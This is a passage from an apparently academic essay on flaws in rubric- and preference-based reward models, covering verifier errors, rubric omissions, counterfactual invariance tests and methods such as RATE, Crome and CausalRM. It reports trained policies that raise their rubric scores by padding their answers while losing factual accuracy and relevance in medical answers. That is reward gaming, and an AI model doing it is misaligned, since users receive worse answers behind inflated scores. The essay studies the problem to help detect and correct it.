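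To measure verifier failure, the researchers had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same responses on the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures cover only new credits, not everything the verifier credited. They probably understate the error rate among new credits, because a credit wasn't counted as wrong if even one panel member agreed with it.

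The mistakes were of three kinds, each about equally common. The verifier accepted one half of a two-part criterion, inferred a claim that the response never made, or gave credit for being on the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. All these mistakes produce scores that conflict with the rubric's requirements, so designers can reject them under either interpretation of a rubric's silence. The panel can also be wrong, though it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

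A better verifier reduced this problem but left the other one. The researchers took the medical policy that they had trained with the strong verifier and had the three panel models compare its answers with those of the base model, the same model before training. Judging by the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

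| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, probably because of what the rubrics contained. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The reward formula allows negative weights, but every weight in these datasets was positive. Over training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the criteria in the first group to 42.5%, while its score on the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length. Some criteria did require the judge to check whether statements were true, but they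 carried only 3.6% of the weight, so a policy could do well while neglecting them.

The second set of judges, described as "rubric-free", used a brief general rubric written by the researchers. It listed five qualities to score, two of which (conciseness and relevance) directly penalise padding, and it told the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. The experiment therefore compared this general rubric with detailed rubrics for each prompt, and it showed that the detailed rubrics left out things the general one included. Whether those things matter is up to the designers, though it is hard to imagine designers of a medical model accepting this loss of factual accuracy for the sake of completeness.

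*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal in medicine, where two judge models that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in about 66% and 94% of pairs. In science the judges disagreed almost completely, and in creative and other writing tasks both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's answers. Training on a list of criteria therefore doesn't always make answers worse.

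The paper also disputes the cause. Its researchers kept the medical criteria word for word and changed only how the verdicts combine into a reward. They measured "appropriateness", the score a judge model gives a policy on physician-written criteria held out from training. Training on the usual weighted sum cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The score was 34.9 when they grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met everything in it, and 36.7 when a judge model gave one score for the whole list. Making the answers 42% shorter gave only 27.1.

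So about a third or more of the loss came from adding up the criteria, not from what they left out. When the criteria are summed, a response that misses the crucial decision can make up the points with minor advice. In the fever example, an answer that doesn't tell the parent to get care can still score 0.5. Most of the loss remained after the change, so omissions could still explain much of it.

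The same paper found that the rubric reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science when the researchers added correct and relevant material that no criterion required. The extra material may have happened to satisfy some criterion, or the judge model may have applied the criteria loosely. Either way, developers who want only the listed criteria to count can't ensure this just by basing the reward on a rubric.

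### What lawyers notice and rubrics miss

If rubrics omit much of what matters, experts who compare two answers should notice differences that a rubric score misses. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 30 legal tasks of the kind that large law firms handle. They needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on rubric scores or comparisons, so for each task they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers each scored answers against a rubric by legal experts on some tasks, and chose the better answer in each pair on others.

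The researchers pooled the lawyers' evaluations for each task and calculated the rank correlation between the resulting order and the intended one, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubrics. Pairwise choices were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for rubrics.

The gap looks much smaller for single judgements. Lawyers who compared two answers picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scored it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation exaggerates the difference because each task has only three levels to rank, and pooling many votes turns a modest preference into a nearly perfect ranking. Rubric scores distinguished the levels much less reliably, so their averages were often in the wrong order.

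The criterion scores help explain why. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics mostly checked for things that the better and worse answers both had or both lacked. Experienced lawyers may recognise depth and strategic judgement but find them hard to put into criteria. Alternatively, these rubrics may have been poor or measured something else. Their authors wrote them before anyone chose the six dimensions, and a client who needs the filing deadline may care more about that than about nuance.

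Making quality levels by prompting has further limits. The prompt raises or lowers all six dimensions together, while a real brief may be deep but imprecise. It may also introduce differences in style that lawyers can notice without assessing the legal analysis. The higher-level answers were almost always longer, which may account for much of the lawyers' preference. The differences between levels were also subtle. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used to check the levels, preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 comparisons. The study is good evidence that lawyers respond to things these rubrics leave out, but it can't establish that they responded only to quality.

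### Clinicians' choices and their safety ratings

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Preferred, Not Safer* that preference is a poor guide to safety. They analysed 26,804 pairwise choices that more than 700 clinicians made between medical answers. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy.

Their most direct evidence comes from about 5,170 choices for which the same clinician had rated both answers. The chosen answer had the lower harmlessness rating in 4.0% of cases and the lower accuracy rating in 2.1%. Clinicians therefore rarely preferred an answer they considered less safe, although they may have rated an answer more kindly because they had chosen it. Ties were much more common. The chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases and on accuracy in 39.0%.

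A tie is not a problem if both answers are safe, since it makes sense to choose the clearer one. Elhassan and colleagues found that "surface" features predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than the safety ratings did, but they counted rated clarity and completeness as surface features along with length. Patients are worse off if they can't follow the instructions, so a preference for clarity is not superficial.

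Forced choices are a serious problem when both answers are dangerous, because one of them still wins. For the model that clinicians preferred most overall, 18.0% of harmlessness ratings were −1 or −2, which the scale treats as clinically meaningful failures. A model can therefore rank first in preference while often giving answers that clinicians consider harmful, although this doesn't show that it was less safe than its rivals, because different models answered different cases. A rubric can set a minimum that pairwise choices can't, and designers shouldn't let an unlisted quality such as a graceful style compensate for falling below it.

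### How strong the presumption is

When a rubric leaves out a feature, that is evidence that its authors didn't want to reward it. The evidence is stronger the more likely they were to list the feature if they had wanted to reward it. Suppose the designers start with even odds that the authors wanted to reward the feature, and assume that authors never list features they don't want to reward. Let q be the probability that the authors would have listed the feature if they had wanted to reward it. After the designers see that it is missing, the odds that the authors didn't want to reward it are 1 to (1 − q).

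An author who wants every answer to carry a disclaimer can easily write that down, so the probability q that the rubric would include it might be 0.9. Its omission then makes it 10 to 1 that the disclaimer was unwanted. An author who values tact or analytical depth may struggle to write a criterion for it that a judge model can check. If q is only 0.2, the odds are 1.25 to 1, so the omission is very weak evidence that the quality was unwanted.

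If a rubric doesn't mention a feature, there is a presumption against rewarding it, and anyone who wants to keep the sensitivity has to give a reason. The presumption is strong for features that are easy to name and check, such as lists, greetings and bold text, and weak for qualities that experts recognise more easily than they can describe. It barely applies to penalties for mistakes, because no rubric can list every mistake, so a reward model can mark down a tenfold overdose even if the rubric has no criterion about doses.

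q also depends on how the rubric was written. It is higher when authors revised the rubric after reading hundreds of responses, because they had a chance to notice what was missing. The medical and science rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. If no designer considered what those rubrics leave out, the omissions are very little evidence of what anyone wants.

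A defender of the sensitivity can overcome the presumption by showing that the feature helps a response serve the purpose of a listed criterion. The link to the benefits form clearly does so if users need it to apply, so the penalty on links is hard to defend even though the rubric never mentions them. The defender can also show that practitioners already expect the feature, ideally by citing a professional guideline. Failing that, she can ask experts to compare responses that meet the same criteria and differ only in the feature. A bare majority wouldn't be enough, because it might reflect the experts' own tastes, but a consistent preference would be strong evidence if the experts stood by it after learning exactly what had swayed them.

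Once someone has made the case for a feature, the designers should add it to the rubric in specific terms. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns about generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. Adding such a criterion would replace an omission with an explicit reward for the wrong thing. A better criterion would specify the purpose of the organisation, such as letting a worried parent find the urgent advice first.

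*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes adding "failure clauses", which cancel the credit for a whole group of criteria if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The evidence that these clauses help is weak so far. Removing them from the paper's method lowered the appropriateness score from 36.8 to 34.5, but scores varied by about that much between training runs.

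## Invariance when a feature is changed and quality is held fixed

Under the invariance criterion, changing a feature of a response should not change its score if the response's quality stays the same. Designers can often apply this criterion even when they can't write down everything that makes an answer good, because they can still tell when two answers are equally good. For example, putting triple spaces between the words of a political answer doesn't improve it, so a higher score for the wider spacing is a mistake, even if no rubric mentions spacing.

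### Strict invariance and a weaker version

Researchers who test text classifiers often change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this practice into a definition. Let Z be something that shouldn't influence a prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, except in cases with probability zero,

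f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This is a strict requirement, because changing Z can also change things that matter. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how helpful readers will find a product review, where Z is the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and the detail helps readers. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore this extra detail, even if it would improve predictions wherever anyone might use the model.

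Strict invariance to lists would therefore be a poor aim for a reward model that scores repair guides, since numbered steps make a guide easier to follow. The criterion for reward models is weaker. Writing Q(x, y) for quality, it requires that

if Q(x, y with A) = Q(x, y without A), then r(x, y with A) = r(x, y without A).

The invariance criterion doesn't specify how much the score should change when quality does. Real scores will also never match exactly, so designers have to decide how large a difference they can tolerate, which depends partly on how much influence the feature should be allowed to have.

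### Direct influence and influence through quality

A causal diagram makes the weaker criterion more precise. Its nodes are the feature A, quality Q and the score r. One arrow runs from A to Q and another from Q to r, so a list can raise the score by making the guide better. A third arrow runs straight from A to r and represents the direct influence, which is whatever the list adds to the score without improving the guide.

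The total effect of adding a list combines both routes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains that one can measure a direct effect by holding everything between cause and outcome constant. Holding quality at a level q gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(q) = E[r | do(A = 1, Q = q)] − E[r | do(A = 0, Q = q)].

E is an average, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the values instead of just observing them. The invariance criterion requires CDE(q) to be zero at every level of quality.

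Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 to the score for each point of quality on a ten-point scale, plus 0.5 whenever the response contains a list. If a list makes a repair guide one point better, its total effect on the score is 0.9, with 0.4 coming from the better quality and 0.5 from the list itself. The designers should want to keep the 0.4 and remove the 0.5. To make the total effect zero, the reward model would have to penalise the list by 0.4, which would cancel the reward for the improvement.

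The direct influence can also vary with quality. If the reward model gives the 0.5 bonus only to good answers, CDE(q) is 0.5 for good answers and zero for poor ones. A single average would hide this, so it is better to report the direct influence at several levels of quality.

A single quality arrow sometimes combines influences that designers would judge differently. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes path-specific effects, which count only the influence that travels along chosen paths. For example, a list might raise the score both because it is easy to scan and because it looks professional, and designers could accept the first influence but not the second.

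Quality is a property of the same text as the feature, so an experimenter can hold quality fixed only by finding an edit that changes the feature and nothing of value. For some features no such edit exists, even though the diagram makes quality look like something that can be set independently.

### Resolving variables

Researchers who study discrimination also have to separate acceptable routes of influence from unacceptable ones. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Adjusted for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls department choice a "resolving variable", a variable that gender influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision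 shows unresolved discrimination if gender can affect it by a path that no resolving variable blocks.

For reward models, quality is the resolving variable. A feature may affect the score by changing quality, and any other path from the feature to the score needs a justification. Kilbertus and colleagues call this default the sceptical viewpoint. They contrast it with a benevolent viewpoint, which allows every path unless it passes through something designers have marked as a proxy, such as a name that reveals an applicant's race. Like the closed and open readings of what a rubric omits, the two viewpoints differ over whether someone must justify an unclassified influence or object to it.

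The causal diagram doesn't explain why department choice should be a resolving variable. Someone who believed that the university had steered women towards crowded departments would draw the same arrows but refuse to treat department choice as resolving. Similarly, designers who disagree about whether looking professional is part of quality could agree on every causal fact about a reward model and still disagree about whether to endorse its preference for lists.

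Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that observed data aren't, in general, enough to determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables. They construct two processes that produce identical statistics for every variable, although the discrimination is resolved in one and unresolved in the other. Anyone who studies a reward model using only existing responses and their scores can run into a similar problem. If every answer with a list is also thorough, a model that rewards thoroughness and a model that rewards lists may give identical scores. But researchers who study reward models can add a list to an answer and score it again, while those who study admissions can't change an applicant's gender to see what the university would have done.

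### Why RATE rewrites every response twice

Scoring an edited response is informative only if the edit changes nothing but what it was meant to change. Language models can produce thousands of edits cheaply, but they tend to tidy up the text as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, which is easiest to understand by comparing it with two simpler methods.

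The naive method compares the average scores of existing responses with and without the feature. If the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos and is unaffected by sentiment will appear to reward positive sentiment.

Rewriting each response once to make a counterfactual pair avoids most of this problem. But GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used for rewriting, nearly always corrected typos too, so the difference in reward between an original and its rewrite includes the effect of the corrected typos.

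RATE has the language model rewrite the rewrite, to put the feature back to its original state, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Both have been through the same tidying, so its effect should cancel out. Writing Re(y, 1) for a rewrite with the feature and Re(y, 0) for one without it, the estimate for a response y that starts with the feature is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

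For a response that starts without the feature, the estimate is r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

Suppose a feature's true effect is 0.5, rewriting adds 0.3 by fixing typos, and a response with both the feature and typos scores 1.0.

| Text | Has the feature | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | no | no | 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
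| Second rewrite | yes | no | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, less than half the true effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, which is correct. The second rewrite doesn't gain another 0.3, because there are no typos left to fix.

The error from a single rewrite has the opposite sign if the response starts without the feature. With the same typos, that response would score 0.5 and its rewrite 1.3, for an estimate of 0.8. The errors would cancel out in a dataset with equal numbers of responses with and without the feature and equally many typos in each group, but not if the typos were concentrated in one group.

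Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, a feature that should make no difference to the score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 when rewritten again to begin with a vowel. The single rewrite therefore suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points, whereas RATE, which compares the two rewrites, correctly finds no effect. As the researchers misspelled a larger share of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates for the whole dataset moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

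### When the cancellation works

RATE gives the right answer on average, and gets closer to it as the dataset grows, under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. A language model that corrected typos when it made an answer warmer, but not when it made one colder, would violate this. The second is that the side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present, so that correct spelling raises the score of a warm answer as much as that of a cold one. Reber and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions to show that the method can work, and do not claim that they always hold.

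The first assumption is harder to meet for length. When a language model shortens an answer, it may drop a caveat, and when it lengthens the result, it has to add something, possibly an example that wasn't in the original. RATE then measures the effect of length as this particular model adds it, including the effect of any new content.

RATE estimates the total effect of changing a feature. It removes the accidental side effects of rewriting but doesn't hold quality fixed. Reber and colleagues also use it to study helpfulness, where the rewrite is supposed to change quality. Designers who want the feature's direct effect must also check whether the two rewrites are equally good.

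The rewrites can also go wrong. In one example, two rewrites were meant to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. They produced a question about folding clothes so that they are "annoyingly the same size", which is nothing like the original. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites to catch such cases, and acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective.

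For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than naive comparisons did, and a larger estimate of the effect of sentiment. The RATE paper concludes that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models was designed to correct several biases in an earlier one, including its preference for length. The RATE estimates suggest that it had improved less on length than it appeared to, and may have started penalising complexity. These results are a good reason to distrust naive comparisons, but they don't show that reward models in general are indifferent to length. Bharadwaj and colleagues still found a preference for wordier versions when they used counterfactual pairs.

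### Training on ordinary data

A team that finds an unwanted direct influence can try to train it away without rewriting responses. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, then penalise departures from them during training.

The pattern an invariant model's scores should follow depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When an annotator reads an answer and then labels it, the text causes the label. If the feature and the label are also correlated because of a common cause, the scores should have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. When a film critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to match, the label causes the text, and the distributions should match only among reviews with the same rating.

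A penalty based on the wrong pattern can be less effective or even make a model more sensitive. Veitch and colleagues ran an experiment on product reviews in which the label caused the text. They planted an artificial marker in common words and then switched it. The switch flipped 1.4% of predictions from the model trained with the right penalty, compared with 2.8% from the best model trained with the wrong one. On a more natural dataset, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

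Showing the right pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be invariant. The method assumes that the parts of a text that the feature doesn't affect are statistically independent of the feature. Where longer answers are also more often correct, forcing scores to match across lengths would make a reward model less sensitive to correctness. For the same reason, the flat line of score against length in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* is weak evidence of invariance. Rewriting the solutions to change only their length would be a better test.

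### Crome: pairs that should differ and pairs that should tie

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, Crome, which trains the reward model on examples of what should and shouldn't matter. A language model names the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. Each original and its rewrite form a "causal" pair, which teaches the reward model to prefer the better version.

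The method also uses "neutral" pairs, which mostly come from swapping the question. Take two answers about a dripping tap, one of them longer and clearer, and present both as answers to a question about the French Revolution. Neither is any use now, so the pair gets a tie label, and training pushes the two scores together. With Δ for the difference between the two scores in a pair, training minimises

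−Σ log σ(Δ) over ordinary and causal pairs + λ · Σ −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] over neutral pairs.

The penalty for a neutral pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives both kinds of penalty the same weight per pair.

Swapping the question has two advantages over paraphrasing an answer and treating the two versions as a tie. It leaves both answers unchanged, while a paraphrase may accidentally change the content. It also covers features nobody has thought of, because the two answers keep all their differences.

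But a tie between two irrelevant answers shows only that a feature such as length has no value in an answer to the wrong question. A reward model could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same low score and still favour longer answers among the relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the lesson carries over to relevant answers using reWordBench, which applies changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and stray punctuation. In their best-performing setup, a model that compares two answers directly, Crome did better than the baselines on 21 of the 23 kinds of change.

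They also measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The table gives this accuracy, in percent, for ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models built on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
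| Harder chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety, and Crome does worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. These figures measure agreement with labels, so they don't directly show that the model has become less sensitive to the wrong features.

The results also depend on the language model that names the attributes and rewrites the answers. For reward models that compare two answers directly, Crome's average lead over RRM was 5.3 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.6 points with the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT. Crome relies on the language model to judge which attributes constitute quality, though it doesn't need a list of bad features.

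### CausalRM: splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which builds the separation into the network. An encoder splits the internal representation of the prompt and response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and the final layer computes the score from the causal part alone. Another layer learns to predict the annotators' choices from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. A decoder learns to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can carry.

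On mathematical problems from outside the training distribution, CausalRM picked the better solution 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On dialogue from outside the training distribution, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. The researchers also trained a policy against each reward model. On the two mathematics benchmarks that matched the training data, the CausalRM policy got 74.0% of final answers right on average, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the standard model and 72.5% for the one trained with the best rival method.

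The most direct test of invariance used a stock opening, "Sure, here is the response:". The researchers added it to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected answers in the training data, and to 30% of each in the test data. On dialogue like that in training, the standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than the same kind of model trained and tested on clean data. CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate in the same comparison.

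This result is impressive, but the split between causal and non-causal parts doesn't fully explain it. When only one answer in a training pair had the stock opening, that answer was preferred about 94% of the time. The training objective pushes anything that predicts the annotators' choices into the causal part, and it has no other information about quality with which to tell a useful answer from a polite opening. The limit on information may explain much of the result, since InfoRM, a rival method with a similar limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points. "Causal" describes what the training procedure is meant to find, but a feature that strongly predicts the labels without improving the answer could still end up in that part.

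### Correlation and sensitivity come apart

Studying more closely which features predict the labels would not solve this problem, because a feature can correlate with a label that doesn't depend on it, and a label can depend on a feature it doesn't correlate with. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows both cases with a toy language.

Every sentence in the toy language names a food, followed by a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". Sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. Suppose reviewers usually like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in any sentence doesn't change the sentiment.

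Now suppose reviewers use negation in half of all sentences, whether or not they liked the food. Positive reviews are evenly divided between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative reviews between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". The words "delicious" and "wasn't" are then each equally common in positive and negative reviews. Neither word predicts sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses a sentence's sentiment.

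Both situations can arise with reward models. Annotators may choose answers with lists more often because those answers happened to have better content, in which case the layout is like "pizza". Hedges could be like "wasn't". Suppose half the hedges in a dataset appear where the evidence is mixed and improve the answer, while the other half appear where the fact is settled and make it worse. Hedging might then have no overall correlation with quality, even though adding or removing a hedge would change the quality of every answer. A designer who made the reward model ignore hedges because they don't predict quality would remove a sensitivity it needs.

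Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. For hedges, we need to know whether the fact in question is settled, and we can't learn that from correlations between hedges and labels.

### Does the test supply a verdict or only apply one?

The main objection to the invariance criterion is that it assumes what it is supposed to decide, because using it requires already knowing whether an edit changed quality. An example is the sentence suggesting professional support to the user who thinks Tupac Shakur is alive. A designer who finds the sentence caring will say that it raised the quality of the response and that the score should have risen too. A colleague who finds it irrelevant but harmless will say that quality stayed the same and that the higher score shows a direct influence of the sentence. Both have the same texts and scores, and they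 can't use the criterion to determine which of them is right.

The research doesn't remove this dependence on judgement. Veitch and colleagues say that whether a dependency is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement" for the analyst. Kilbertus and colleagues define resolving variables by what "we accept". Crome gets the judgement from a language model, and CausalRM gets it from annotators' choices.

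The best reply is that designers learn much more from the test than they have to judge beforehand. Eisenstein doubts that anyone can build a complete causal model of language, but points out that partial ones are often available. For example, we don't need a theory of sentiment to know that a film review's sentiment should not depend on which actors it names. Designers likewise don't need a theory of quality to agree that a repair guide is just as good with round bullets as with square ones. If the score changes with the bullets, they have found an error that none of them had anticipated, and they can check thousands of other guides for it without judging the quality of each one.

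Designers can also use the test to discover aspects of quality they missed. Suppose a designer judges two versions of an answer equally good, then learns that the reward model scores one of them half a point higher. To defend the difference, she has to identify something of value that she overlooked. She may find it, but Wu's experiment, in which annotators readily justified choices they had never made, suggests that she may also make something up. Designers should therefore record which pairs they consider equal before they see the scores.

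The judges also need an option to say that the two answers are equally good, because a tied vote can't establish that quality stayed fixed. If half of them prefer the answer with the sentence about professional support and half prefer the one without it, they may be evenly divided about something that matters a great deal to all of them.

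## Features that cannot be changed without changing quality

The invariance criterion requires pairs of answers that differ in one feature but are equally good. Designers can easily make such pairs for bullet shapes or triple spaces. Pairs that differ in detail, clarity or completeness are harder to make, because almost any edit that changes one of these also makes the answer better or worse.

### Three reasons why an edit fails

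Sometimes the rewriting model makes changes it wasn't asked to make, as when GPT-4o corrected typos. A more precise model would leave the spelling alone, and if none is available, RATE's second rewrite can often cancel out the correction.

If a feature affects quality, even a careful rewrite can't change the feature without changing quality. Suppose a user asks how to bring a boiler back up to pressure, and the rewriting tool lengthens the answer by adding what the gauge should read when the system is cold. The user is now less likely to overfill the boiler, so the longer answer is better.

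Some features, such as clarity, are part of quality. A clearer answer is better unless something else about it gets worse, so even a perfect tool couldn't make an answer clearer and keep everything else the same without also making it better.

When an edit changes both a feature and quality, designers can find out why by trying to describe an answer in which the feature changes but quality doesn't. If they can describe one but their editing tool doesn't produce it, they need a better tool. If they can describe one only for certain readers, such as a heating engineer who already knows the right pressure, the feature is a cause of quality. If they can't describe one for any reader, the feature is part of quality.

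Length can raise all of these problems. A tool that shortens an answer may drop a caveat by accident, the extra words in a longer answer may help the reader, and an answer usually needs some length to be complete.

### Interventions that leave too much open

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar difficulty. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman criticised studies of how much obesity shortens life because they did not specify how people's weight would change. Two ways of reaching the same body mass index may carry different risks of death, so "the effect of obesity" could refer to many effects.

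In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A person can have a medium total with high LDL and low HDL, or the reverse. In their example, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A randomised trial of lowering total cholesterol would produce a single number that depended on which diets or drugs the researchers used, and the researchers could not tell this from the results. If researchers know nothing more, Spirtes and Scheines recommend reporting the whole range.

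The effect of length on a reward model's score can depend on how the length is changed. A rewriting model can add 100 words of useful facts or 100 words of repetition, and the reward model may score the two versions differently. Reber and colleagues accept that such ambiguity is unavoidable and try to reduce it through the rewrite instruction. For example, asking only for a "more helpful" answer is more ambiguous than also asking for additional relevant information. A more precise instruction makes the result easier to interpret, but it also changes which feature the experiment measures.

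Some researchers think the demand for well-defined interventions is itself poorly defined. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to* VanderWeele and colleagues, complain that the approach behind the demand leaves it unclear what an intervention is. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, doubts that anyone can give a rigorous general definition and makes the standard depend on the effect under study. For example, setting total cholesterol may be too ambiguous for predicting heart disease but precise enough for predicting another outcome.

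Ambiguity is also harmless if every way of making the change has the same effect. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, a medium total carries a risk of 0.3 whatever the mix. In a reward model, this would be undesirable. If 100 words of padding and 100 words of facts raised the score equally, length would have a well-defined effect, but only because the score didn't depend on what the added words said.

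Dong adds that an intervention can be good enough to measure a total effect but not a direct one. For example, designers can clarify an answer in a specified way and record how much its score rises, but they can't hold quality fixed at the same time to find the direct effect of clarity.

### Variables that can't be set separately

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) argues that some choices of variables suit causal analysis better than others. One condition he has proposed is independent fixability, which requires that an intervention could set each variable to any of its values, whatever the others' values. Total cholesterol, LDL and HDL fail this condition because fixing any two determines the third. Quality and its parts fail it for the same reason.

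A small model shows what goes wrong. Suppose quality is the average of clarity C and completeness K, so Q = (C + K)/2, and the reward model's score is r = aC + bK. Raising clarity by one point while holding quality fixed forces completeness down by one point, so the score changes by

a − b.

The formula for direct influence therefore measures whether the reward model trades clarity against completeness at the same rate as the designers, not how much clarity influences the score. The result would be zero whether a and b were both 0.1 or both 10. The comparison of rates is still useful to know, and designers can test it by writing two answers that they consider equally good overall, one clearer and the other more complete, and comparing their scores.

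A fair test of clarity has to let the wording change, because clarity can't change unless the wording does. Philosophers of mind have long debated a similar question. Some say that a belief can't cause an action, because it makes no further difference once the underlying brain state is held fixed. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. If a belief can't change unless the brain does, a fair test has to let both change.

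One objection is that the test then can't show whether the score responds to clarity or only to the wording that produces it. Philosophers still disagree too. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) build what they consider the strongest version of the argument against Woodward's approach, then propose a way to overcome it. In practice, designers can address the objection by making answers clearer in several different ways. If shorter sentences and definitions of technical terms each raise the score, clarity explains the results better than either kind of edit does alone.

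### Features that make something what it is

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a more fundamental objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one can change any causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for social categories, starting with religion.

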